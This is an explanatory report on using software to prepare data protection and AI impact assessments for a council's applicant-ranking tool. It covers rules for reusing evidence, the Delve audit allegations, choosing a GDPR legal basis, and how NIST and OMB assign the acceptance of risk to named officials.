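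California's regulations allow one risk assessment for a comparable set of processing activities, meaning similar activities that present similar risks to consumers' privacy. In the regulations' example, a toy retailer that collects the same details from children in all its shops and uses them for two kinds of mailing needs only one assessment. A business may also reuse an assessment it made under another law, but it must add anything California requires that the other law does not. For example, a private employer that used the EDPB's form for its DPIA would have to add the approver's name and position.

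None of these laws sets a measurable standard for similarity. Software can list the differences between two projects, such as a new group of applicants or a different hosting company, but a person has to decide whether those differences matter.

### Filling a FRIA from a DPIA

Pandit and Rintamäki propose a tool that would fill in part of a FRIA from a completed DPIA. They list 18 kinds of information that a DPIA requires, from the purposes of the processing to its location, and compare these with what a FRIA requires. A person could enter the DPIA's results into the tool, or the tool could extract them automatically, which would only work if both documents followed a common machine-readable format.

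The comparison also shows what the tool could not carry over. A FRIA has no place for the legal basis, and a DPIA often lacks information about the system's origin, training data and planned changes. A DPIA may also contain nothing about non-personal data or the screens people use to operate the system and see explanations of its outputs.

Other parts overlap only partly. The GDPR's specific safeguards mostly protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, while the AI Act also covers human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If a tool copied only the safeguards from a DPIA focused on security, the FRIA would contain too little about those additional subjects. A FRIA also has to consider people the AI system may exclude. The harm to an applicant the hiring tool never shows to a recruiter may be easy to overlook in a document about how the council handles data.

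When the tool records whether the deployer's purpose is compatible with the one for which the provider built the system, Pandit and Rintamäki want it also to record who made that judgement and when, whether the system has changed since, and which documents support it. A later reviewer can then tell whether the answer still applies. Recording these details would be useful for all evidence reuse.

Pandit and Rintamäki did not build or test the tool, and they leave a detailed comparison of the two laws to future work. Their design supports automatically transferring a system's description, which is mostly factual. It offers much less support for transferring the assessment of harm, because the two laws use different terms and criteria to assess harm.

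### OSCAL and FedRAMP 20x

A common format already exists for one kind of evidence, security controls such as encryption and access restrictions. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US standards institute NIST, expresses the controls, their implementation and the results of assessments as structured data in XML, JSON or YAML, as Knox Systems' *What Is OSCAL?* explains. A program can then look up a control, the system it belongs to and the latest test, and compare them with last year's, instead of having to interpret a sentence like "backups are encrypted" in a Word document.

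Adoption has been slow. NIST began work on OSCAL in 2018 with FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and released version 1.0.0 in 2021. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first OSCAL submissions to FedRAMP to 2022. According to the same history, the programme office started over with OSCAL in 2024, shut the work down in 2025 and left it to industry in 2026.

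In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed requiring every cloud provider in its established process, known as Rev5, to supply machine-readable data, and the proposal included the use of OSCAL. In March it decided to require only some machine-readable data for systems with low or moderate security requirements and to accept most of the material as semi-structured text. It will no longer accept Word and Excel files. Knox Systems (2026), which sells FedRAMP services, reports that the final rules date from 24 June and that the requirements took effect on 30 September. Knox also describes OSCAL as the mandated format, which goes further than the March decision.

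FedRAMP 20x, a separate and more ambitious programme, began as a pilot in March 2025. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP signals acceleration of requirements for machine readable packages* describes its aims as continuous monitoring and full-scale automation, with extensive requirements for machine-readable data. By May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) had published a recap of the second phase and a page on the third. A-LIGN's *FedRAMP 20x* estimated that the third phase, which opens the programme widely to systems with low and moderate requirements, would come in the second half of 2026, followed by a pilot for the highest class. On that timetable, 20x would move from pilot to general use around the end of the year.

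Continuous monitoring reduces the need to reuse old evidence because a program can retest a setting every day. It can check encryption this way, but not whether recruiters read low-ranked applications. A structured format such as OSCAL does not verify what people enter, so if someone records a safeguard that does not exist, the format will only spread the error faster.

The council is not subject to FedRAMP, but it can ask whether the vendor has its security evidence in OSCAL. The council needs its own simple record for everything else in the DPIA.

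### Rules for reuse

Each piece of evidence should have a record with six entries. The software may reuse the evidence automatically only if all six are complete and none rules out reuse.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original document or person, not an assessment that copied it | The vendor's hosting contract, clause 8 |
| Date | The day on which someone last checked the evidence | 14 January 2027 |
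| System version | The version that the evidence describes | Version 4.0 of the hiring tool |
| Scope | The organisation, people and purpose that it covers | All the vendor's customers in the EU |
| Expiry | The day after which someone must check it again | 14 January 2030 |
| Changes | The events that end reuse before then | A new hosting company or an amended contract |

Recording the original source and date of reused evidence prevents old errors from looking like fresh evidence. Suppose someone misreads a contract in 2023, and assessments in 2024, 2025 and 2026 copy the mistake. Software that searches the council's files will find four documents containing the same claim, the latest only months old. If each copy keeps the original source and date, the software will treat them as one piece of evidence from 2023.

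Expiry dates should depend on how quickly each kind of fact tends to change. If a proportion *c* of such facts changes each year, the proportion still true after *t* years is (1 − *c*)ᵗ. For example, if 3% of vendors' storage locations change each year, 91% (0.97³) will still be correct after three years. Lists of who has access to a system might change at 40% a year, so 60% would be correct after one year and 92% after two months. A council that wants at least 90% of its reused facts to be correct could therefore set expiry at three years for storage locations and two months for access lists. It can estimate each rate by rechecking 50 year-old facts of that kind and counting how many have changed.

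An expiry date is only a backstop for changes that nobody notices. Known changes should end reuse at once, but they need not invalidate the whole assessment:

- If the vendor retrains the ranking model, the council needs new accuracy results and has to reconsider the ratings that relied on the old ones. The storage location can stay.
- If the vendor moves its servers or hires a subcontractor, the council has to check the security evidence and any transfers of data to other countries.
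- If the council uses the tool for a new purpose or a new group of people, it has to reconsider every conclusion.
- If a court or regulator interprets the law differently, the facts stay the same, but the conclusions that depend on the old interpretation need a fresh review.
- If a complaint or an incident shows that a statement was false, someone has to check everything that relied on it, including in other assessments.

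To follow these rules, the software needs a record of which conclusions depend on which facts. It already creates this record during drafting, when it lists the facts behind each risk. When a fact changes, the software can mark the affected ratings as open and notify the person who made them.

As with triage, the rules for reuse should be stricter for reassuring evidence than for warnings. The software may carry over a warning from any earlier assessment, even an old one about a different version, because the reviewer can delete the warning if it no longer applies. It may carry over reassuring evidence only if that evidence meets all six conditions.

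### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a former client's allegations against the US company Delve gave an extreme example of what reuse without such rules could look like. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security attestations, mainly SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts Delve's valuation at $300 million.

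*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyses leaked reports, most of them drafts. Its pseudonymous author, whose employer was a Delve client, worked with people from other clients on the analysis. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about automatic device scanning, and 492 had the same grammatical mistake. According to DeepDelver, clients contributed only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

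The figure of 493 counts reports that share particular sentences. It is weaker evidence than it sounds in summaries that call the reports nearly identical, because companies that use the same template will have sentences in common. The test results are harder to explain by a shared template. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers during the period. In every report, the conclusion about incidents was missing the same word, and the conclusion for cybersecurity insurance was about incidents instead.

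DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's test procedures, results and overall verdict, although the client had not yet supplied its description or signature. Some had strings such as "sdf" where the client's name belonged. The only change DeepDelver found between the draft and final reports for one client, Ziina, was the auditor's digital signature. Clients could also adopt ready-made risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that, according to DeepDelver, had never taken place.

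Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the overlap to standard sets of controls and describes the minutes and policies as templates for customers to review and change. Standard controls would explain similar descriptions, but not why an auditor's conclusions were in a draft before the client had described its system, and the response does not address this.

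In early April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, took a different tone, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The Tech reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had by then removed Delve from its directory.

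Chio (2026), whose company sells software for checking vendors, reports in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations were still unproven in late May. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has nevertheless tightened its checks on SOC 2 work in general. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, warns of audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such audits do not meet professional standards, according to the AICPA's guidance. One file is often not enough to detect the problem, so peer reviewers who see signs of it may compare several, often about five.

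The council can do the same with its own assessments. It should expect two projects on the same server to have the same text about backups. But if five unrelated projects have the same risk ratings in the same words, the software has probably copied conclusions, and someone should reopen all five.

Comparison will not detect a false statement that appears only once. To find such statements, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends picking five to ten controls at random and checking that current evidence exists for each. If 30% of the controls in a report have no evidence, a check of ten will find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If only 5% have none, the probability is 40%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing largely invented reports but often miss isolated errors.

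DeepDelver also admits that their own company, a client, knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. Ready-made text makes this easy, so the council's software should leave a field empty until it has evidence about the council itself.

### The other council's DPIA

The other council completed its DPIA in March 2025, for version 3 of the hiring tool. The vendor is now offering version 4. The software splits the document into 60 separate statements and applies the reuse rules to each. These six are typical:

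| Statement in the other council's DPIA | What the check finds | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor stores applications in Frankfurt | The vendor's draft contract names the same data centre | The software reuses it, with the contract as the source |
| A recruiter reads every application before a rejection | This council plans to read only some low-ranked applications | The recruitment manager replaces it |
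| The tool ranks 4% of suitable applicants too low | The test used version 3 and gives no separate rate for career breaks | The vendor has to supply new results |
| Unfair ranking is a low risk | The rating relied on the previous two statements | The project team makes its own rating |
| Ranking by machine is proportionate | The other council had 9,000 applicants a year | This council decides for itself |
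| Two applicants complained that the tool misread foreign qualifications | Nobody knows whether version 4 still does this | It stays in the draft until the vendor shows that it has fixed the problem |

Of the 60 statements, 40 are facts about the vendor and its product. The software can match 32 of these to current documents and adds them to the draft. The recruitment manager receives the other eight, along with nine statements about how the other council works. The manager therefore has 17 statements to check instead of 60, and also opens the sources for five of the 32, chosen at random.

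The vendor's security report has to meet the same conditions. An IT specialist checks who tested the controls, whether the report covers version 4 and when the test period ended. For a SOC 2 report, the specialist also asks the auditor to confirm in writing that it designed and carried out its own tests, as IANS advises Delve's customers.

The remaining 11 statements are four test results and seven conclusions. The software sends the test results to the vendor and asks for figures on version 4. It leaves the conclusions out of the draft, but the project team can read the other council's reasons after writing down its own. One of these conclusions is the other council's choice of legal basis, which the council's own legal team now has to consider for itself.

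## Deciding the legal basis

The council cannot simply adopt the other council's legal basis, because the right choice depends on the purpose of the processing and the applicable national law. Software can list a project's purposes, match each one to possible legal bases, and point out missing facts and contradictions. A person has to decide whether the processing is necessary and, if the organisation relies on its legitimate interests, whether the interests of the people affected outweigh its own.

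### The six legal bases and the extra condition for sensitive data

Under Article 6(1) of the GDPR, processing is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies. None ranks above the others, but the choice affects which rights people have over the processing.

| Legal basis | Example | Effect on people's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A council emails a newsletter to residents who signed up | They can withdraw consent at any time |
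| A contract, or steps a person requests before entering one | A council pays an employee's salary | No general right to object |
| A legal obligation | A council reports salaries to the tax authority | No general right to object |
| Someone's vital interests | A council gives paramedics the name of an unconscious visitor | No general right to object |
| A task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority | A council issues parking permits | They can object, and the council must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue |
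| Legitimate interests | A shop investigates thefts | They can object, on the same terms |

Consent rarely suits recruitment, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Consent given to public authorities is also doubtful under the GDPR's recitals, because these authorities usually have more power than the people they deal with.

In addition to a legal basis, Article 9 requires an exception for processing special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership. The exceptions include explicit consent and authorisation under employment law, but not legitimate interests. An employer could therefore have a legal basis for reading applications and still break the law when its software processes an applicant's account of an illness. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public would not apply, because a letter to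 one employer is not public.

### Why each purpose needs its own legal basis

In its template explainer, the EDPB tells controllers to analyse the legal basis separately for each purpose, including secondary ones. A single entry such as "recruitment" can hide a purpose that would lack a legal basis if assessed separately. For example, the council may need to read applications to fill a post, but it does not need to let the vendor use them to improve its product. If the vendor did so for its own benefit, it would probably be a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis. The council would also need a legal basis for giving the vendor the data.

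The council must also tell applicants the purposes and legal basis when it collects their data. If it gets the basis wrong, it misinforms every applicant, and some may not learn that they could have objected.

### What software can prepare

The software can find the hiring tool's purposes in the contract, the manual and the triage form, and suggest legal bases for each.

| Purpose | Possible legal bases | What a person has to find out or decide |
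|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants | Public-interest task, steps before a contract, or legitimate interests | Whether recruitment is one of the council's tasks, and whether ranking is necessary |
| Keep scores in case a rejected applicant sues | Legal obligation, public-interest task or legitimate interests | How long a claim remains possible |
| Suggest rejected applicants for later vacancies | Consent | Whether applicants can refuse without harming their current application |
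| Let the vendor improve its product | None found for the council | Whether to prohibit this in the contract |

Software can also compare the proposed legal basis with how the system works. If a draft relies on consent but applicants cannot submit the form without ticking the consent box, the software should show the reviewer both facts. It can also flag a draft that relies on a legal obligation without citing a law.

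Deciding whether a tool is necessary takes more than a calculation. Suppose a private logistics company buys a tool that ranks job applications, and it receives 2,000 applications a year. At six minutes each, its recruiters would need 200 hours to read them all. If they read only the 600 highest-ranked applications, they would need 60 hours. But a simple filter that removes people without the required driving licence might leave 1,300 applications, or 130 hours of reading. Ranking would save 70 hours a year compared with the filter, at a greater risk to applicants. Software can work out these figures, but someone who runs the company's recruitment has to decide whether the company needs those 70 hours.

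### The legitimate-interests test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) are the current guidance on legitimate interests, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The EDPB says this basis is not a "last resort", but controllers should not default to it just because it seems less restrictive than the others. Before processing begins, controllers must assess and document three conditions, all of which must hold. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the same test to developing and using AI models.

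The first condition is that the controller or someone else pursues a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, distinguishes an interest, which is the benefit the controller wants, from a purpose, which is what it processes the data for. The logistics company's interest might be to fill drivers' jobs before deliveries fall behind, and its purpose would be to rank applicants.

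In October 2024 the CJEU confirmed in a case about the Dutch tennis association, C-621/22, that a commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest. But EU Law Analysis (2024) calls it a "total misunderstanding" to conclude that a company's commercial interests alone are enough to use people's data without consent. Software can improve the wording of an interest, but a manager has to confirm that the interest is real. For example, a company that hires two drivers a year has no present need to process thousands of applications quickly.

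The second condition is necessity. The company must ask whether it could reasonably achieve its interest just as effectively by less intrusive means. This requires judgement about how much less effective an alternative can be before it no longer counts, and how much effort the company can reasonably accept. If the licence filter would let the company fill its vacancies on time, the case for ranking is weak. The EDPB also tells regulators to look closely at the amount of personal data, so the company should consider whether the tool needs cover letters.

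The third condition requires the company to balance its interest against the applicants' interests. The factors include the effect on applicants, what they can reasonably expect, and any measures that limit the harm. A driver who sends a CV probably expects a recruiter to read it, and may not expect software to decide whether a recruiter sees it. It would help if the job advert told applicants about the ranking, but the EDPB treats such information as only one of several elements.

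Someone has to decide how much each factor matters, such as whether a 2% chance that a good applicant goes unnoticed is acceptable if everyone else gets an answer a week earlier. A program could assign points to both sides and compare the totals, but whoever chose the points would already have made that decision, perhaps for a different job and different applicants.

Measures that limit the harm can change the outcome, but the EDPB's 2024 opinion warns against confusing them with measures the law requires anyway. Encrypting applications is ordinary security under the GDPR, whereas having a recruiter read a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications could count as an additional measure. According to Wery, the 2026 guidelines also require the balance to take account of the benefits of the processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already imposes. The two documents may be compatible if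 required safeguards reduce the harm that goes into the balance, and additional ones are needed when applicants' interests still prevail. A lawyer should settle that interpretation before anyone builds it into assessment software.

The software also has to use the right version of the guidelines. The first version, from October 2024, was a consultation draft, and version 2.0 replaced it on 10 November 2026. The EDPB's template explainer, from March 2026, still links to the draft. The EDPB has published a copy with tracked changes and a flowchart for the assessment. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the test to the collection of online data for AI training. They are a consultation draft and cover only private organisations.

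If an organisation uses someone else's AI model and the model still contains personal data from its training, the EDPB expects regulators to consider whether the organisation checked that the developer processed those data lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and it should be more detailed when the use is riskier. For a hiring tool, software can search for decisions against the vendor, but a lawyer has to decide whether "we use publicly available CVs" is an adequate answer when the tool affects people's chances of a job.

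Newman (2026) reports in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* that an Irish data protection commissioner said the authority can review whether AI providers apply the balancing test correctly. Under the new guidelines, authorities should not unduly replace the assessment of a controller that acted reasonably, although Wery considers it unclear how far this limits them. An organisation can hardly ask a regulator to respect its judgement if nobody there weighed the interests, so it has a practical reason to record who did and why.

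### What the Irish regulator found

Ireland's Data Protection Commission sees many of these assessments because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its work on AI from 2021 to 2025. Over those years, the regulator discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other compliance documents.

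The Data Protection Commission (2026) names the use of legitimate interests for AI training as a critical focus. It reports significant improvements in how companies handle the legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Most of its discussions led to recommendations. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, writes that 25% of the regulator's contacts with controllers now concern AI, and 79% of those concern generative AI.

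Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of supervisory decisions involved transparency problems. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as to keep fraudsters from learning how to evade a detection system. The regulator replied that informing people afterwards does not excuse a failure to inform them before the processing.

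The 72% figure does not measure how often companies chose the wrong legal basis. The regulator's supervision is also voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries, and it mostly concerns large companies that can afford specialist lawyers, so smaller organisations may well do worse. The finding on transparency is still relevant to the choice of legal basis, because an organisation cannot tell people its basis until it has settled on one.

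Formal decisions give a less favourable picture. McIntyre compiled a digest for the EDPB of published decisions on legitimate interests in cross-border cases. PPC Land reports that controllers in these cases often used legitimate interests as a flexible fallback and failed to carry out the assessment before they began processing. Regulators' decisions include many organisations that did something wrong, so they cannot show how common this is. But assessment software can prevent late assessments by blocking the launch until a named person has entered a decision on each purpose. The software should not fill in that decision itself, because the assessment would then be completed on time but lack substance.

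### Legal bases approved in advance

Software can apply a legal basis that a lawyer has already approved for a standard purpose. For example, a council reports its employees' pay to the tax authority every month under the same law. A lawyer who has confirmed that legal basis once adds nothing by confirming it again for each new payroll program.

Approving the legal basis for standard purposes in advance can save considerable time. Suppose the council's 200 projects a year have 400 purposes, of which 240 are standard. If a lawyer would otherwise spend 20 minutes on each standard purpose, advance approval saves 80 hours a year, which the lawyer can spend on the other 160 purposes. It also makes the results more consistent, since a language model that chooses a basis afresh each time may choose different ones for two identical payroll programs.

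The EDPB's documents support this practice to some extent. The template explainer lets controllers refer to an existing legitimate-interests analysis, provided they report any assumptions it makes about safeguards and residual risks. Discussing the 2024 draft guidelines, the National Law Review predicted that many organisations would rely on legitimate interests where their use resembled one of the examples, such as network security. The examples still require a balancing test, so resembling one is not enough.

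Advance approval is riskier for legitimate interests than for legal obligations, because the balance depends on the circumstances. It can work if the approval describes those circumstances so narrowly that the next project raises no new question. For example, a company's lawyer could approve relying on legitimate interests to keep employees' login records for 30 days, for security only, with access limited to two administrators. Using the same records to measure when employees start work would be a new purpose.

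An approval should set limits that software can check, and the software should apply the approval only to projects that meet all of them. The next table compares the hiring tool with an approval that the council's lawyers gave for receiving and storing job applications.

| Limit in the approval | The hiring tool | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: receive applications and let recruiters read them | Also scores and ranks applicants | No |
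| People: applicants for council jobs | The same | Yes |
| Data: the documents that applicants send | Those documents and a score | No |
| Recipients: recruiters and human resources | Also the vendor | No |
| Storage: six months after the post is filled | Unknown for the scores | Cannot tell |

The software should split the project, use this approval for receiving and storing the documents within the council, and send the rest to a lawyer. A program that matched projects to approvals by the word "recruitment" would also have applied the approval to the ranking. If the software cannot determine whether a limit applies, it should treat the purpose as new.

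Some facts should rule out advance approval unless the lawyer expressly considered them. These include special categories of data, children, scoring of people and any transfer of data to a new recipient. Someone must also confirm, at least once for each project, that the safeguards the lawyer assumed are in operation.

Approvals need an owner, and they should expire under the same rules as reused evidence. For example, every approval based on legitimate interests had to be reviewed again when the EDPB replaced its guidelines. An approval that is valid in one country may also not be valid in another. McIntyre (2026), in *Legitimate interest in practice*, was surprised by how much the concept can differ between member states. A company with offices in Spain and Poland should therefore have its approvals checked under both countries' laws.

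An error in an approval affects every project that relies on it, so one wrong approval used by 40 projects leaves the council with 40 unlawful purposes. The council can find and correct them together if the software records which projects used the approval. A second lawyer should check each approval before it takes effect, which is practical because one check covers many projects.

### The council's choice

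The council's software proposes legitimate interests as the legal basis for ranking applicants. It describes the interest as "efficient recruitment" and cites the vendor's standard privacy notice, which the vendor wrote mainly for private employers.

The logistics company could rely on legitimate interests if it passed the test and complied with national employment law. Article 6(1) bars public authorities, such as the council, from using this basis for processing "in the performance of their tasks". The reason given in the recitals is that legislators should provide the legal basis for such processing. The council's software should therefore automatically send every proposal to use legitimate interests to a lawyer.

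Recruitment may or may not count as one of a council's tasks. The words "in the performance of their tasks" suggest that authorities also do things that are not tasks in this sense, and hiring could be one of them because every employer does it. On that view, a council that hires a gardener acts much like a private company. But a council can perform its tasks only through its employees, and national law often regulates how public bodies select them. Reading "tasks" narrowly would also let an authority avoid asking whether any law permits what it does. The answer may differ between countries, and perhaps between hiring a gardener and hiring an official who issues fines.

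The head of legal services reads the EDPB's section on public authorities and the national rules on public employment, which require councils to fill posts by open competition and on merit. The head of legal services concludes that recruitment is one of the council's tasks and chooses the public-interest basis over legitimate interests. A law has to lay down the task but need not mention software. The council still has to show that ranking by machine is necessary for the task.

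Human resources reports that most vacancies attract fewer than 50 applications, which recruiters can easily read in full, but a few attract several hundred. The head of legal services therefore accepts the ranking as necessary only for vacancies with more than 100 applicants. The software could have counted the applicants for each vacancy, but the threshold of 100 is a judgement, and the record gives the reasons for it.

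The cover letters need a separate decision under Article 9. The vendor confirms that the council can stop the tool from reading them, and the head of legal services makes doing so a condition. CVs can still reveal sensitive facts, such as a job at a trade union or a year of sick leave. National employment law lets public employers handle such details in applications if they do not use them to assess applicants, so the vendor also has to show that the tool ignores these details.

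The new legal basis also changes one of the planned safeguards. The draft DPIA lets applicants object within ten days of a rejection. But people can object to processing for a public-interest task as soon as it concerns them, and the council must tell them about this right no later than its first communication with them. Human resources adds a notice of this right to the application form, and a recruiter will read the application of anyone who objects to the ranking.

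## Accepting risk and granting exceptions

The council now has a legal basis for ranking applicants, but even with every planned safeguard, the tool will rank some good applicants too low. Someone has to decide whether to use the tool despite this residual risk. Software can calculate the risk and identify who has the authority to accept it, but only a person can accept it, either for one project or through a rule that covers many small ones. A person also has to approve every exception, which is a time-limited permission to depart from an internal rule or required safeguard.

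### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern sets the policies, roles and culture for managing risk, and supports the other three functions.
- Map establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
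- Measure tests the system and tracks its risks.
- Manage ranks the risks, responds to them and monitors the results.

Each function consists of numbered outcomes. Five of them bear on who decides about a risk.

| Outcome | What NIST asks for | What the council could do |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks | Make the chief executive answerable for the hiring tool, even where others decide on the chief executive's behalf |
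| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies define and separate the roles of people and AI, and the oversight of AI systems | State in writing that the drafting software may propose a risk rating but may not accept a risk |
| MAP 1.5 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance | Decide how many overlooked applicants it would tolerate before it sees any test results |
| MANAGE 1.1 | The organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed | Ask whether the ranking really helps recruiters, as well as what could go wrong |
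| MANAGE 1.4 | The organisation documents the residual risks to later buyers and end users | List what could still go wrong for applicants as well as for recruiters |

MANAGE 1.1 does not specify who makes the decision. Read together with GOVERN 2.3, it probably lets executives delegate the decision while they remain responsible for it. If the council followed the wording of MANAGE 1.4 literally, its list of residual risks would leave out applicants, because its end users are its recruiters. MAP 5 covers effects on individuals and communities, so the list should cover them too.

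In MANAGE 1.3, NIST lists accepting a risk as one of four responses, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. Transferring a risk works poorly when the harm falls on other people. The council could have the vendor pay for any discrimination claims, but a good applicant whom the tool overlooked would still not get the job.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and sets no risk tolerance. A council could achieve every outcome it lists while choosing to tolerate the loss of one good applicant in five. The council therefore cannot tell whether a product's risks are acceptable from a vendor's statement that the product follows the framework.

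NIST is revising the framework. According to a note in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of the five outcomes mentions these subjects, but GOVERN 3.2 is under a heading on workforce diversity, so its number may change. The wording may change too, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that agencies do not have to rewrite existing documents. An organisation that uses the outcomes in its own policy should quote their text and give the framework version, because the numbers alone may become misleading.

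### Named officials in US federal agencies

Under binding rules, a particular official at a US federal agency decides whether to accept a risk. Circular A-130 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, requires agencies to authorise their information systems. NIST's Special Publication 800-37 (second revision, 2018) sets out a seven-step process for this, from preparation to monitoring. In the authorisation step, a senior official reads the security and privacy assessments and a list of known weaknesses with deadlines for fixing them. The official either accepts the remaining risk, often with conditions and an end date, or refuses to let the system operate. A representative may do the preparatory work, but the official cannot delegate the decision or the signature. Only government personnel can hold the role, which excludes contractors and software.

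OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21, sets additional rules for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, such as decisions about access to employment. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

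Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who was not involved in development reviews the assessment. The person who accepts the risk must receive any comments from that review and sign. OMB encourages agencies to give this responsibility to officials accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials know best what the system is worth, but they also have a reason to underrate its risks, which makes the independent comments important.

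According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI will mirror the existing process for government IT. M-25-21 nevertheless keeps the decision to accept an AI system's risks separate from the decision to authorise its security, and agencies must still follow Circular A-130. An official who authorises a system's security has not accepted the risk that it treats people unfairly. Likewise, the IT specialist's approval of the vendor's security report should not count as the council's acceptance of the risk that the ranking is unfair.

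Under M-25-21, only the agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, may waive a required practice such as testing, and the officer may not delegate the decision to a subordinate. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must also report the waiver and its supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it after significant changes. The agency must normally publish a summary.

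This division is sensible, because accepting a risk is a decision within the rules, while a waiver changes what the rules require. Its weakness is that chief AI officers also promote the use of AI. The fact sheet calls them "change agents and AI advocates", which makes them a doubtful choice for deciding when a safeguard can be left out. The council should give decisions on exceptions to someone who does not promote the project.

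An agency does not need a waiver if it concludes that its system is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants is likely to fall outside this category. That may be right for a tool that summarises applications which recruiters read anyway. But if nobody opens the lowest-ranked applications, the ranking was surely a principal basis for rejecting them. Classifying a system as not high-impact can matter more than a waiver, because it removes all the required practices at once and has no expiry date. Where M-25-21 presumes a use to be high-impact, an official must therefore justify any other conclusion in writing.

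M-25-21 appears to still be in force. The White House still listed it among OMB's memos in July 2026, and no later memo's title suggested a replacement.

### Why a risk score cannot accept a risk

A risk score estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Accepting the risk means deciding that the project is worth it, which also depends on the benefits, the alternatives and who would suffer the harm. Suppose two of the council's projects have the same score. One helps social workers find elderly residents without heating during a cold spell, and the other saves recruiters some reading. The council could reasonably accept the risk for the heating project but not for the recruitment project.

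In *Challenges in Digital Compliance*, Kokoulina writes that harm to people's rights depends more on context than financial risk does and is harder to measure. Financial risks are also hard to define, but they have measures such as volatility and familiar consequences such as lost funds. In her view, deciding what to protect and what counts as a threat to it is a normative exercise, which raises the question of who is competent to do it.

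Accountability is another reason to require a person to make the decision. When the council accepts the risk of a wrong ranking, the applicants bear that risk, unlike a company that risks a fire in its own warehouse. The applicants are entitled to a decision by someone who can explain it and who can lose the authority to decide if the explanation is poor. A score can be part of that explanation, but a person must still be accountable for the decision.

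One might object that organizations routinely accept low risks on the basis of a score alone. The council's leaflet translator passed triage with two points out of twelve, and no official considered its risks. Requiring a signature for each such project would waste time, and managers would get used to signing without reading.

Whoever approves a rule that lets low-scoring projects pass without human review accepts the risks of all those projects in advance. The software only determines which projects the rule covers. The rule therefore needs a review date and a named approver with enough authority to accept the combined risk. Someone who would readily accept a 1% risk from one project might not accept the combined risk of many. If 160 projects pass in a year and each has an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%.

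The approver's acceptance also covers only projects that actually meet the rule. If the translator turned out to store residents' letters, nobody would have accepted that risk.

### High residual risk and the data protection authority

The GDPR limits which risks an organisation can accept on its own. Article 36 requires a controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins if the DPIA indicates a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce. The article's wording refers to the risk without the controller's measures, which could cover almost every project that needs a DPIA, but the recitals and the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines clarify that it concerns the residual risk, which remains after those measures. The guidelines' examples of an unacceptably high residual risk include serious consequences that people may be unable to overcome, such as a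 layoff.

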